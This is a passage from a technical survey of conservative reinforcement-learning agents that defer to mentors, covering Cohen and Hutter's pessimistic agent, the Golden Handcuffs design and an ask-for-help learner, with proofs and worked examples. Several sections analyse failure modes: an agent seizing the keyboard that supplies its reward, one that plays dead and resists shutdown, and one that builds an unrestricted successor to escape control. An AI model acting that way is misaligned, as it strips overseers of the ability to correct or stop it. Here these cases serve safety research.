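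The new agent relies on much weaker assumptions. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far, and mistakes may be permanent. The main assumption is that the agent has a countable list of world-models (possibly infinite, but with a number for each entry) that includes the true world.

### Ranking the possible worlds

The agent gives each world-model ν a prior weight w(ν) and updates it by Bayes' rule:

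$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \propto w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Here a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step, and h_{<t} is the history of all three before step t. A model loses weight relative to those that gave a higher probability to what happened.

The agent then collects world-models into a set, starting with the heaviest, until the set holds more than a share β of the total weight. It follows the policy whose worst value within this set is highest:

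$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

This is the maximin rule, where β determines which hypotheses count as plausible. Cohen and Hutter would call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". They scale values to lie between 0 and 1, the same range as rewards.

Suppose the agent has four world-models and is choosing between a novel plan and a familiar one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
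|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Running total | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Value of the novel plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Value of the familiar plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.95, the first three models are enough. The novel plan's worst value among them is 0.7, so the novel plan beats the familiar one. At β = 0.97, the agent also has to include the fourth model, which lowers the novel plan's worst value to 0, and the familiar plan wins.

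The novel plan has an expected value of 0.832, so an agent that maximised expected value would easily choose it. The pessimistic agent's decision changes abruptly at β = 0.96. Below that value, the fourth model does not affect the decision, however bad the world it describes.

Cohen and Hutter adapted the rule from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which plans for the best world in its set and so tends to explore. They replaced the maximum over worlds with a minimum, which makes the agent tend not to explore.

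### When the agent hands over

An agent that avoided everything new would never learn that most new things are harmless. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy the designers already trust, that can choose actions for it. The agent keeps a second list of hypotheses, this one about how the mentor behaves, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts.

At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their posterior probabilities. It works out the value X of acting like that mentor in that world. It compares this with Y, its own pessimistic value, which is the best worst case it can find. It also draws some positive noise Z, for example a number chosen evenly between 0 and 2. The agent hands over to the mentor if

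$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0$$

In the example with β = 0.97, the agent intends to follow the familiar plan, so Y is 0.5. Suppose it considers the mentor equally likely to favour either plan. If it draws the mentor-model in which the mentor favours the familiar plan, X is also 0.5 and it doesn't ask. If it draws the other mentor-model and the first world-model, X is 0.9 and it asks when Z is below 0.4, which has a probability of 0.2. Across all combinations, the agent has about a 9% chance of asking at this step.

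Suppose the mentor takes over, follows the novel plan, and receives an ordinary reward. The fourth world-model predicted no reward, so its weight falls to zero. The novel plan is now worth at least 0.7 in every remaining model, and the agent can adopt it.

The noise can be arbitrarily small, so the agent has some chance of asking the mentor even when the mentor's advantage is slight. The noise can also exceed 1, the largest possible gap between X and Y, so the agent always has some chance of acting on its own unless Y is zero.

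If Y is zero, every policy's worst case is no reward ever again, and the agent always asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. To stop it from recurring forever, the people who provide the rewards have to keep them above some small positive amount. The agent will then still consider zero reward possible but will never receive it.

### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's in value, and the agent's probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero.

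The argument begins with the fact that each world-model either comes to agree with the true world about what will happen or loses all its weight in the limit. After a long enough time, every model in the agent's set makes good predictions about the policy the agent is following, so the worst case for this policy is close to its true value. Now suppose the mentor's policy remained better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The agent would ask at those steps with at least some minimum probability, and would therefore keep seeing what the mentor's actions lead to. Its worst case for those actions would become accurate too. But the agent always chooses the policy with the best worst case, so it would have chosen the mentor's actions, which contradicts the assumption. (The full proof has to extend this one step further into the future at a time, until discounting makes the remaining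 difference too small to matter.)

Neither result indicates how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, and traps, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, make ordinary regret bounds impossible. Ebtekar and Cohen, who obtained rates for a simpler agent in 2026, list the lack of rates as a weakness of the earlier work. The agent may also never stop asking, even though its probability of asking falls to zero. If that probability fell as 1/t, for example, the agent would ask about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the expected total would keep growing without limit.

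The comparison with the mentor also has the weakness that Plaut and colleagues identified in other guarantees. A robot at the bottom of the pond counts as matching the mentor, because the mentor could do no better from there. Any guarantee that the robot stays out of the pond has to come from a separate safety result.

### Respecting precedent

The safety result is about events, which are sets of histories that each end in an action. An event E happens when the agent's history, including the action it just chose, is in E. For example, E could contain every history that ends with the robot driving onto the flower bed.

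Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. If E does happen, the mentor chose the action. Here μ is the true world, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive number that depends on the event. Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem.

The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world, which they write μ_E. The copy behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until E happens, both worlds give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays at its original value, which is c_E:

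$$c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}$$

If β is close enough to 1, the models left out of the agent's set have less total weight than μ_E, so μ_E must be in the set. A policy whose next action makes E happen is worth zero in μ_E, so its worst case is zero. The agent prefers any policy whose worst case is above zero. If there is none, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses.

The weight of μ_E could still fall so low that the agent leaves it out. Because the ratio is fixed, this can only happen if the weight of the true world falls too. Misleading evidence can lower the true world's weight for a while, but by a standard theorem about fair games, the probability that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. (If the probability were higher, a gambler could make an average profit in a fair game by quitting as soon as his stake reached c times its starting value.) The agent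 leaves out μ_E only if the weight of the true world falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below, which gives the bound above.

The proof also requires μ_E to be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. μ_E is the true world plus a check for E at every step, so it is also on the list if a program can run that check within suitable limits.

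Designers can build an agent that covers the event E without formally defining it, as long as they can put an upper limit on how hard E would be to check. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen's forum post about the paper (michaelcohen, 2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead".

This version of the joint claim is much stronger than the one from the garden example. If the mentor always walks around the flower bed and never crosses the pond, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably avoid both, even if the reward function doesn't mention flowers and the robot doesn't know about ice. For the same reason, the robot will probably never take any action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program can check which actions those are. The robot also has no reason to cause an unprecedented event as a means to something else, since its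 worst-case value from that point on is zero.

Cohen and Hutter rely only on what the mentor does when he is in control, so he doesn't have to recognise danger either. Some other schemes have a person watch the agent and intervene before it does something disastrous. That person may fail to see that a complicated sequence of actions will end badly, even though he would never stumble into it himself.

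### The price in β

Suppose c_E = 0.001 and w(μ) = 0.01, and the designers want the probability of failure to be at most 1%. They need

$$1-\beta = 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.0000001$$

The agent has to be 99.99999% pessimistic. At 99%, the formula gives a lower bound of −999 on a probability, which guarantees nothing.

As a rough guide, Cohen and Hutter suggest that such an agent should act on a pattern if it is more confident in the pattern than it is pessimistic. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to do better than people at many tasks, because people often overlook patterns for which the evidence is that strong. But the bound in this example requires far more pessimism. The agent can ignore only one ten-millionth of its probability, so it would need much stronger evidence before it could depart from what the mentor does.

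Experience can improve one of the two factors, w(μ). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for an initial period and then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raises w(μ) to 0.5, the designers can make 1 − β fifty times larger. The safety bound for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does not include w(μ).

However, no amount of safe experience changes c_E, because μ_E matches the true world on all of it. Even if w(μ) were close to 1, the agent would still have to be about 99.999% pessimistic.

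A c_E of 0.001 is generous. A common choice of prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. On this prior, a c_E of 0.001 means the event can be described in about ten bits, little more than one typed character. If the description takes 100 bits, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰. As michaelcohen puts it, β has to be higher for less simple events. To set β, designers who can't define the catastrophe would still have to guess how long its definition would be.

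The length also depends on the language of the description. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose measuring length for a reader who already has all the available background information. A few words can specify the whole text of *Hamlet* to a reader who knows where to find it. A prior of this kind could give an event such as "somebody gets hurt" quite a short description, and so make the bound less demanding, but that is only a guess.

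The bound fails only if the weight of the true world falls too far, which is the same chance occurrence for every event. A single β therefore covers all events with a c_E of at least 0.001, with a total failure probability of 1%.

Unfortunately, many of those events are harmless. "The clock reaches step 1,000" is easy to describe, and no action can prevent it. If β is high enough, the agent's set at that step includes a model that predicts zero reward whatever the agent does, so the agent has to defer to the mentor. The mentor acts as usual, a reward arrives, and the model drops out of the set. The same thing can then happen with the next harmless new event.

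This is the pot-of-gold problem again, except that the mentor can now show the agent that the gold is safe. *safety cases for pessimism*, a later post that builds on the paper, acknowledges that an agent can't act if every action has some plausible account of how it will end badly. It suggests more data showing that certain courses of action turned out fine. But someone has to collect that data, and a more pessimistic agent needs more of it before it starts to act. michaelcohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's post, says that if β is high enough for people to be confident that the agent is safe, the agent may always defer and be of no use.

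Shah nevertheless thinks the general idea is underrated, because avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. He compares it to inverse reward design, which also relies on cautious planning for safety.

### Only the first time

The theorem covers only events that have not happened before. Suppose the mentor is late one morning and cuts across the flower bed, and the reward continues as usual. This observation rules out μ_E, and the theorem no longer applies to the robot crossing the flowers.

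The theorem also applies to more specific events, such as "the robot crosses the flowers for a second time" or "the robot crosses the flowers in May", each of which has its own copy of the true world. But these events take longer to describe, so the designers need a higher β to cover them, and each new crossing by the mentor sets another precedent. This matters for side effects, which are often small harms that people commit now and then but would hate to see repeated a thousand times.

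The theorem also doesn't rule out delayed harm. Suppose the robot leaves a heater next to a curtain, and an hour later the house burns down. Every history after that belongs to the event "the house has burned down", whatever the robot does next. All its policies are then worth zero in μ_E, so it hands control to the mentor, who takes the action that formally completes the event. This satisfies the theorem, even though the robot's earlier action caused the fire.

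michaelcohen has an answer to this. "The robot takes an action that will probably lead to a fire" is also an event, and it happens as soon as the robot leaves the heater there. The theorem therefore applies to the careless action itself. But checking whether an action will probably lead to a fire is harder than checking whether a house has burned down, and may exceed the limits on time and memory that define the agent's list of models.

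The original μ_E does provide some protection against delayed harm, since a policy that leads to E loses all reward from then on. This protection weakens as the delay grows. If each step counts for 0.99 as much as the one before, a plan that earns the maximum reward for 100 steps before the fire is still worth about 0.63 in μ_E, which is more than a familiar plan worth 0.5.

### The coin-flip mentor

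Cohen and Hutter wondered whether an extremely pessimistic agent would become a copy of its mentor, and found a simple counterexample.

The agent has two actions, heads and tails. The mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 1/2, so the mentor earns 3/4 on average. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β below 1, the agent's long-run share of heads is strictly above one half. Their proof uses the performance result, which implies that the agent's value from each step on must eventually be close to 3/4 or higher, including at steps where it chooses tails. If the agent never made up for tails by choosing heads more than half the time, its value at those steps would be too low, because it would get the worse reward first.

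The example shows that the agent can improve on its mentor, which is the main reason to want such an agent instead of an imitator. It also shows that the agent lacks a particular safety guarantee. If the mentor made every choice, an observer trying to work out whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure that it was biased. If the agent is choosing, the observer is certain to reach that level of confidence eventually.

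This seems to conflict with the precedent theorem, since "the observer becomes 99% sure" is an event that hasn't happened before. If β is high enough for the theorem to cover this event, both results hold, and together they imply that the mentor will probably make the flip that convinces the observer. The agent can bring the count close to the threshold, and an ordinary flip by the mentor can then cross it. This is harmless in the example, but it means that designers have to trust the mentor in situations that the agent has created and that the mentor might never have reached alone.

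*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) provides the missing guarantee for an agent that only imitates. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability. If the demonstrator flips a coin, for example, the imitator might assign 0.45 to heads and 0.45 to tails, and ask one time in ten. This limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, and the requests quickly become rarer. However, an agent that only imitates the coin flipper has no reason to choose heads more often, even if heads would be better.

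How far the pessimistic agent could surpass a human mentor in a complex world is an open question. The coin-flip example is the only case in the paper where Cohen and Hutter prove that it does better, and they leave the rest to informal argument and future experiments. The only stronger performance guarantee they knew of for general environments was that the agent eventually becomes optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter examined the dangers of that guarantee, which rules out safe behaviour, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020).

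### Tampering with the reward

Cohen and Hutter also give what they call an informal argument that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose people in an office in Oxford judge the agent's work and type its reward on a keyboard. The agent might hypothesize that its reward depends on how satisfied the people are, or that it depends on which keys somebody presses. Both hypotheses fit the past equally well, because satisfied people have always pressed the right keys.

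Suppose ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both hypotheses. Taking over the keyboard is worth 1 if only the keys matter, but 0.05 if the people's satisfaction matters, because they would be very unhappy about it. If the agent gives the keyboard hypothesis a probability of 0.8, taking over the keyboard has an expected value of 0.81, so an agent that maximises expected value will do it. An agent with β of 0.8 or more has to include both hypotheses in its set. Its worst case for taking over the keyboard is then 0.05, compared with 0.7 for ordinary work, so it continues to work.

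An ordinary Bayesian agent might also want to tamper once to find out which hypothesis is right. This would be both unsafe exploration and exploitation of a flaw in the reward, and the same minimum over models discourages both. michaelcohen suspects that this protection requires much less pessimism than the theorem does, because the harmless hypothesis should have a fair amount of weight anyway.

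The argument fails if the hypothesis about satisfaction has too little weight to enter the set, or if the agent finds a way to tamper that leaves the people satisfied. Cohen and Hutter describe the danger of tampering as a worrying informal argument and their answer as a reassuring one, and say that, in the spirit of pessimism, readers should take the worrying one more seriously. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, a thesis that develops this theory further, argues that, under several assumptions, sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would probably have both the incentive and the ability to interfere with their reward, with catastrophic consequences.

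### An agent that nobody can run

All the guarantees assume that the true world, μ, is on the agent's list of models. The proof begins by copying μ, so it fails if μ is not on the list. A longer list makes the assumption more plausible, and Cohen and Hutter note that the assumption would be harmless if the list contained every world-model that a computer can approximate in a certain technical sense. But nobody can compute the exact posterior over such a list. With a short list, the agent is feasible but the assumption is doubtful, much as with the reward functions in Lavaland.

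The planning is hopeless too. Cohen and Hutter provide an algorithm that approximates the agent for a smaller class of models by examining every possible history up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If the agent has four actions, two possible observations and two possible rewards, the number of histories of this length has 553 digits. (The algorithm also takes the worst model separately at each step, as the more robust planner in Lavaland did, which is at least as cautious as taking the worst model for a whole policy.)

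Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate. This may be possible, since Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian reasoning over all computer programs. But the safety proof depends on the agent always keeping a model with a tiny weight in its set, and a rough approximation could easily drop that model.

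michaelcohen suggests replacing the minimum over models with an adversary. The agent proposes a plan, and the adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the plan look bad. The agent would then be only as cautious as the adversary is good at searching. If the adversary fails to come up with ice under the snow, the robot drives across the pond.

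## An agent taught to expect high rewards: Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, six years after the pessimistic agent, Cohen and Aram Ebtekar published a simpler design. Their agent maximises ordinary expected value instead of looking for the worst plausible world. It is cautious because its prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose, even though the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

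### Little to gain and much to lose

Suppose L is 100. A familiar plan brings a reward of 0.9 at every step. A novel plan promises 1.0 at every step, but with probability p it ends in disaster straight away, and the reward is −100 forever. If we scale values in the same way as rewards, the novel plan is worth

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-100) = 1 - 101p$$

This falls below 0.9 once p exceeds 0.1/101, or just under one in a thousand. If the prior allowed nothing worse than 0, the agent would accept a risk of up to one in ten.

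The answer is quite different if the disaster lasts only one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first step makes up 1% of a plan's value, so the novel plan is worth 1 − 1.01p. The agent would accept a risk of up to about 9.9%.

The garden robot showed the same effect on a smaller scale. Even when maximising expected value, it avoided the short cut if the possible disaster was worse than −52. Ebtekar and Cohen make every possible disaster that bad and keep the possible gains small. An agent that already earns 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, and even an agent that earns nothing would refuse a 1% risk of permanent disaster for the promise of 1.0. The name compares the agent to an employee whose pay is so good that no other job is worth the risk.

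Designers can get the same effect without changing the prior, whose rewards range from 0 to 1, by rescaling the real rewards to the top of that range. For L = 100, the real rewards would lie between about 0.99 and 1.

The agent still needs a reason to think the novel plan might end in disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen get this from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can describe, and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment.

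As the robot drives along the familiar path and collects ordinary rewards, the programs that predict −100 there lose their weight. But nothing it sees on the path is evidence against the programs that predict −100 from its first trip across the flower bed, just as nothing was evidence against μ_E in Cohen and Hutter's proof.

### When a mentor takes over

Like the 2020 agent, this one can hand control to a mentor, but it may have more than one. At each step, if no mentor is already in control, the agent calculates the expected value of its best plan. If that value is −1 or lower, it lets a mentor choose the next action.

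With L = 100, the value of the best plan falls to −1 when the chance of immediate, permanent disaster is about 2%, roughly twenty times the risk at which the agent gave up the novel plan above. The thresholds differ because the agent can reject a risky plan whenever it has a safer one, but it hands over only when even its safest option looks dangerous. If every option had a 1% risk of disaster, the agent would keep acting on its own.

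The agent also hands over at random, because its caution might otherwise stop it from ever learning about a good strategy that a mentor knows. At step t, it starts a rollout, in which a randomly chosen mentor acts for many steps in a row, with probability η(t). The rollout lasts for H(t) steps:

$$\eta(t) = t^{-1/3}, \qquad H(t) = \frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

Rollouts have to be long because a mentor's strategy may take a while to pay off. Over time they become longer but much rarer.

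Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's doubts lead to only a limited number of hand-overs. If the real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the predicted value is −1 or lower, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is again the prior weight of the true world. With L = 100, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.01, the limit is about 46,000 steps.

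The proof had to get round a problem that Cohen and Hutter pointed out in 2020. With this kind of prior, an agent's confidence that rewards will never be negative may grow more slowly than any computable function. But the agent becomes confident about the near future much sooner, and discounting makes the near future account for most of a plan's value.

### How long the agent needs its mentors

The main performance result compares the agent with the best of its mentors, leaving out any that it chooses too rarely. Ebtekar and Cohen fix a small margin ε and count the steps, among the first T, at which the best mentor's policy would be worth at least ε more than the agent's. They prove that this count grows more slowly than T to the power ⅔ + ε, so the share of such steps falls to zero. This is progress over the 2020 agent, which had no such rate.

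Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret of order T to the power ⅔ + ε. Their theorem bounds the number of bad steps and the sum of the squared shortfalls. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a weaker but still sublinear bound, roughly T to the power ⅚, on the sum of the unsquared shortfalls. The comparison also restarts from wherever the agent has ended up, so a robot at the bottom of the pond counts as doing well by this measure too.

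The share of time that the mentors are in control also falls to zero, but very slowly. The table gives that share for γ = 0.99, ignoring the hand-overs for safety. These figures are calculated from the stated schedule, and Ebtekar and Cohen don't report them.

| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of rollout | Share of steps taken by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10% | 115 | 93% |
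| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

At one million steps, the agent acts for 99 steps on average between rollouts, and then a mentor acts for 230. The mentors' share of steps falls below one half after about 22 million steps and below 10% only after about 50 billion, which would take about 1,600 years at one action per second.

A less far-sighted agent needs much less help from mentors. With γ = 0.9, the mentors' share is about 19% at one million steps and falls below 10% after about 15 million. Designers could also choose a different schedule, but they would need a new proof.

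The constants in the theorem are also large. With L = 100, γ = 0.99, w(μ) = 0.01 and a single mentor, the limit on the sum of squared shortfalls is higher than T, and therefore uninformative, until T reaches about 17 quadrillion. With ten equally likely mentors, the largest term is a hundred times larger. These are worst-case limits and the agent might learn far faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

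### How new a moment is

The safety result depends on a measure of novelty called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment.

A moment is new, in this sense, if a short program can single it out from everything that came before. "Stop when the robot first drives onto the flower bed" is a short program, so that moment is very new. An ordinary trip along the path is less new, because the shortest program for it may be "stop at the 73,912th trip", which has to spell out a long number.

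Ebtekar and Cohen also use a related quantity, the stopping probability. It adds up all the programs p that halt at the end of history h, and counts each one less the longer it is:

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h) = \sum_{p\ \text{halts at}\ h} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. A program can halt only once in any history, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in the agent's life add up to less than 1, and so fewer than a hundred moments can have a stopping probability of 0.01 or more. This limits the trouble caused by harmless new events, such as the clock reaching step 1,000, because the agent can't keep meeting moments this new.

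The proof combines stopping programs with world-models. Take any world-model that fits the history so far, and any program that halts at the present moment. A short extra program, i, can run the two side by side. It passes on the world-model's predictions until the other program halts, and from then on it predicts a reward of −L. The prior contains all these combinations, so the agent must give permanent disaster a probability of at least

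$$2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

The value of its best plan is therefore at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

If the moment is new enough, this is −1 or lower and a mentor takes over. The same argument applies just after the agent chooses an action. If the agent is still in control, its best action has a value above −1, so that action can't make the history too new.

Now let E be an event, such as the robot driving onto the flower bed, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can check whether E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent's own choices never bring about E before a mentor does, as long as

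$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E.

Cohen and Hutter proved their precedent theorem using an altered copy of the true world. Ebtekar and Cohen in effect alter every surviving world-model at once. The condition then no longer depends on the weight of the true world, and the chance of failure from misleading evidence disappears.

### After the first time

The precedent theorem gave little protection once a mentor had crossed the flowers. The new result also applies to later occasions. The agent can choose to bring about E for the nth time only if

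$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1) > L \times 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If L is a thousand times larger than it has to be to cover the first crossing, the robot won't choose to cross the flowers until they have been crossed 36 times. This helps against small, occasional side effects but only delays the harm. If the mentors keep taking the shortcut, the robot will eventually be free to take it too.

The larger L also protects better against delayed harm. The plan that led to a fire after 100 steps was still worth 0.63 when the fire ended all reward. If the agent instead receives −100 at every step after the fire, the plan is worth about −36.

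### The price in L

The L needed for this guarantee doubles with every extra bit in the description of E. If K(E) and C add up to 100 bits, L has to be more than 10³⁰. The value used in the examples, L = 100, covers only events for which K(E) and C add up to less than seven bits. C includes the length of the program i, which is more than seven bits in any ordinary programming language, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing at L = 100, although that value does make the agent cautious.

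A larger L also means more time with the mentors. The limit on hand-overs for safety grows in proportion to L, and with L = 10³⁰ it is more than 10³² steps. The limit on the shortfall against the best mentor has terms that grow with the square and the cube of L. The two guarantees can't both be useful at such values, though this doesn't show that a very cautious agent would be useless in practice. Ebtekar and Cohen ran no experiments, and say that experiments are needed to show whether designers can find a setting suitable for real tasks.

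The table compares the two agents.

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst case among plausible world-models | Expected value with rewards down to −L |
| Mentors | One | One or more |
| Hand-over | When a sampled mentor in a sampled world looks better, or the worst case is zero | At random times, or when predicted value is −1 or lower |
| Performance | Matches the mentor in the limit, with no rate | Close to the best mentor on all but about T to the power ⅔ steps |
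| Events covered | Those a program can check within set limits on time and memory | Those a program can check at all |
| Safety | Fails with probability at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)) | Doesn't fail if L is at least 2 to the power K(E) + C |
| Computation | Not computable with the widest class of models, and feasible only with very simple ones | Not computable |

The newer agent is better on every line except the last. Its safety bound is tighter, but Ebtekar and Cohen derive it from a prior over all programs, which no computer can evaluate. They note that designers could restrict the prior, as Cohen and Hutter did, to guard against events that are quick to check, but the resulting algorithm would still be very slow.

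With several mentors, the agent can learn from whichever is best, but any one of them can set a precedent, so the agent's safety depends on the least careful mentor.

### What the handcuffs leave loose

This agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't reach the pot of gold either. If a result takes more skill than any mentor has, and a short program can recognise it, the agent can't be the first to achieve it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can formally verify that those mentors are safe.

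As in the coin-flip example, the mentors also have to handle whatever situation they inherit, such as a robot halfway across the pond. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors to avoid every bad event in such situations.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design to an agent that has a shutdown button but plans as if nobody will ever press it. Such an agent has no reason to guard the button. But it may learn that its operators would scrap an agent whose button didn't work, and decide to play dead whenever they press it. Playing dead reduces its reward, so it has a motive to stop them from pressing the button. The Golden Handcuffs agent similarly plans as if it will never hand over control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust, because the signal to hand over control comes from the agent's own predictions, and a mentor can then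 redirect it or shut it down.

The last problem Ebtekar and Cohen raise is that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but be unable to stop the successor. The safety result covers building a successor if a short enough program can recognise that act from the agent's history. But a successor could be a few lines of code on somebody else's computer, and it is hard to see what short program would detect that. They leave this problem to future work.

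### A trained model in place of the ideal one

They also hope that existing machine learning could provide a workable version, since large neural networks seem to share some of AIXI's bias toward simple explanations. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) examined how much of the theory would still hold if a trained model replaced the ideal predictor.

Suwandi starts with a model that predicts almost as well as the ideal on average during training. Its remaining errors may be concentrated in situations the agent will later reach. Suppose the average error is a thousandth of a bit, the agent takes some action a hundred times as often as the policy that produced the training data, and the true world has a prior weight of one in a thousand. The factors of 100 and 1,000 can multiply, so the error can grow by a factor of about 100,000. This happens only if the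 history already contains evidence about which world the agent is in. He proves that a penalty of this order occurs in infinitely many computable worlds, and that it can occur even when the model is computable.

A model with a perfect training score can still predict anything about actions that nobody took in training. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent's model predicts that an action worth 0.9 is worth only 0.1, so the agent always takes a safe action worth 0.5 and never discovers the error.

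For Golden Handcuffs, the opposite error is more worrying. The agent's safety depends on it giving weight to some improbable worlds in which an untried action leads to −L. Real rewards are never negative, so a model trained only on the agent's own records would be unlikely to predict a reward of −L. Designers would have to train it on invented worlds that contain disasters. Suwandi's analysis assumes something like this, with training worlds drawn from the prior.

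A large L also magnifies small errors. An error of one percentage point in the probability of permanent disaster changes a plan's value by about 1 when L = 100, and an error in the thirtieth decimal place does the same when L = 10³⁰.

Suwandi works out how accurate a model has to be for an approximate agent to hand over when the ideal agent would. He also gives a more cautious threshold at which the approximate agent never misses a hand-over that the ideal agent would make. But the less probable the agent's history is, the more accurate the model has to be, and Suwandi shows that this requirement is unavoidable. He also gives a counterexample in which the approximate agent agrees with the ideal one about when to hand over, but doesn't avoid the same events.

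## A learner that asks for help in unfamiliar situations

Nobody can run either of the agents with mentors described so far, because both have to weigh an enormous list of possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that needs no such list. It tries to act as its mentor would, without trying to predict what its actions will lead to, and it asks the mentor for help whenever its situation is too unlike the ones it has already asked about.

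### Multiplying the chances

At each step the agent receives an input, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows it what he would do. The payoff μ, a number between 0 and 1, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at this step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

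The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here x is the input, y is the agent's action and π^m is the mentor's policy.

Small risks at each step do much more damage when the objective is a product than when it is a sum. A robot that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin at every step will survive a thousand steps about 37% of the time, but ten thousand steps only about one time in 22,000. The usual aim of sublinear regret, where the average loss per step shrinks to zero, is therefore too weak. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to shrink to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This is possible even though the total risk can only rise with each step, because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from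 the first step when T is larger.

The agent never observes its payoffs. A robot that crosses the pond learns that the ice held, but not whether the ice had a 2% chance of breaking. The payoffs therefore don't affect what the agent does, and any guarantee about its behaviour holds for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

This is another form of the joint claim from the garden example. The robot acts the same way whether the catastrophe is a ruined flower bed or a wrecked robot, so one guarantee can cover both. The robot also doesn't use a reward function, so a gap in one can't affect what it does. If the robot can tell which situations are alike, the flowers are as safe as the mentor would keep them.

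Low regret means little if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues think that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if no such person exists.

### Advice for similar situations

The agent has to be able to use advice about one situation in another, since it will rarely meet exactly the same input twice. Plaut and colleagues assume that there is some number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

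$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

They call this local generalisation. The agent is in situation x, and the inequality compares what the mentor would do in x with what he would do in x′. If x and x′ are close, his advice for x′ is nearly as good in x as his advice for x.

Suppose the input is the ice's thickness in centimetres and L is 0.02. The mentor crossed the pond when the ice was 12 centimetres thick, but today it is 11 centimetres thick and he would walk round it. A robot that copies the earlier crossing adds at most two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

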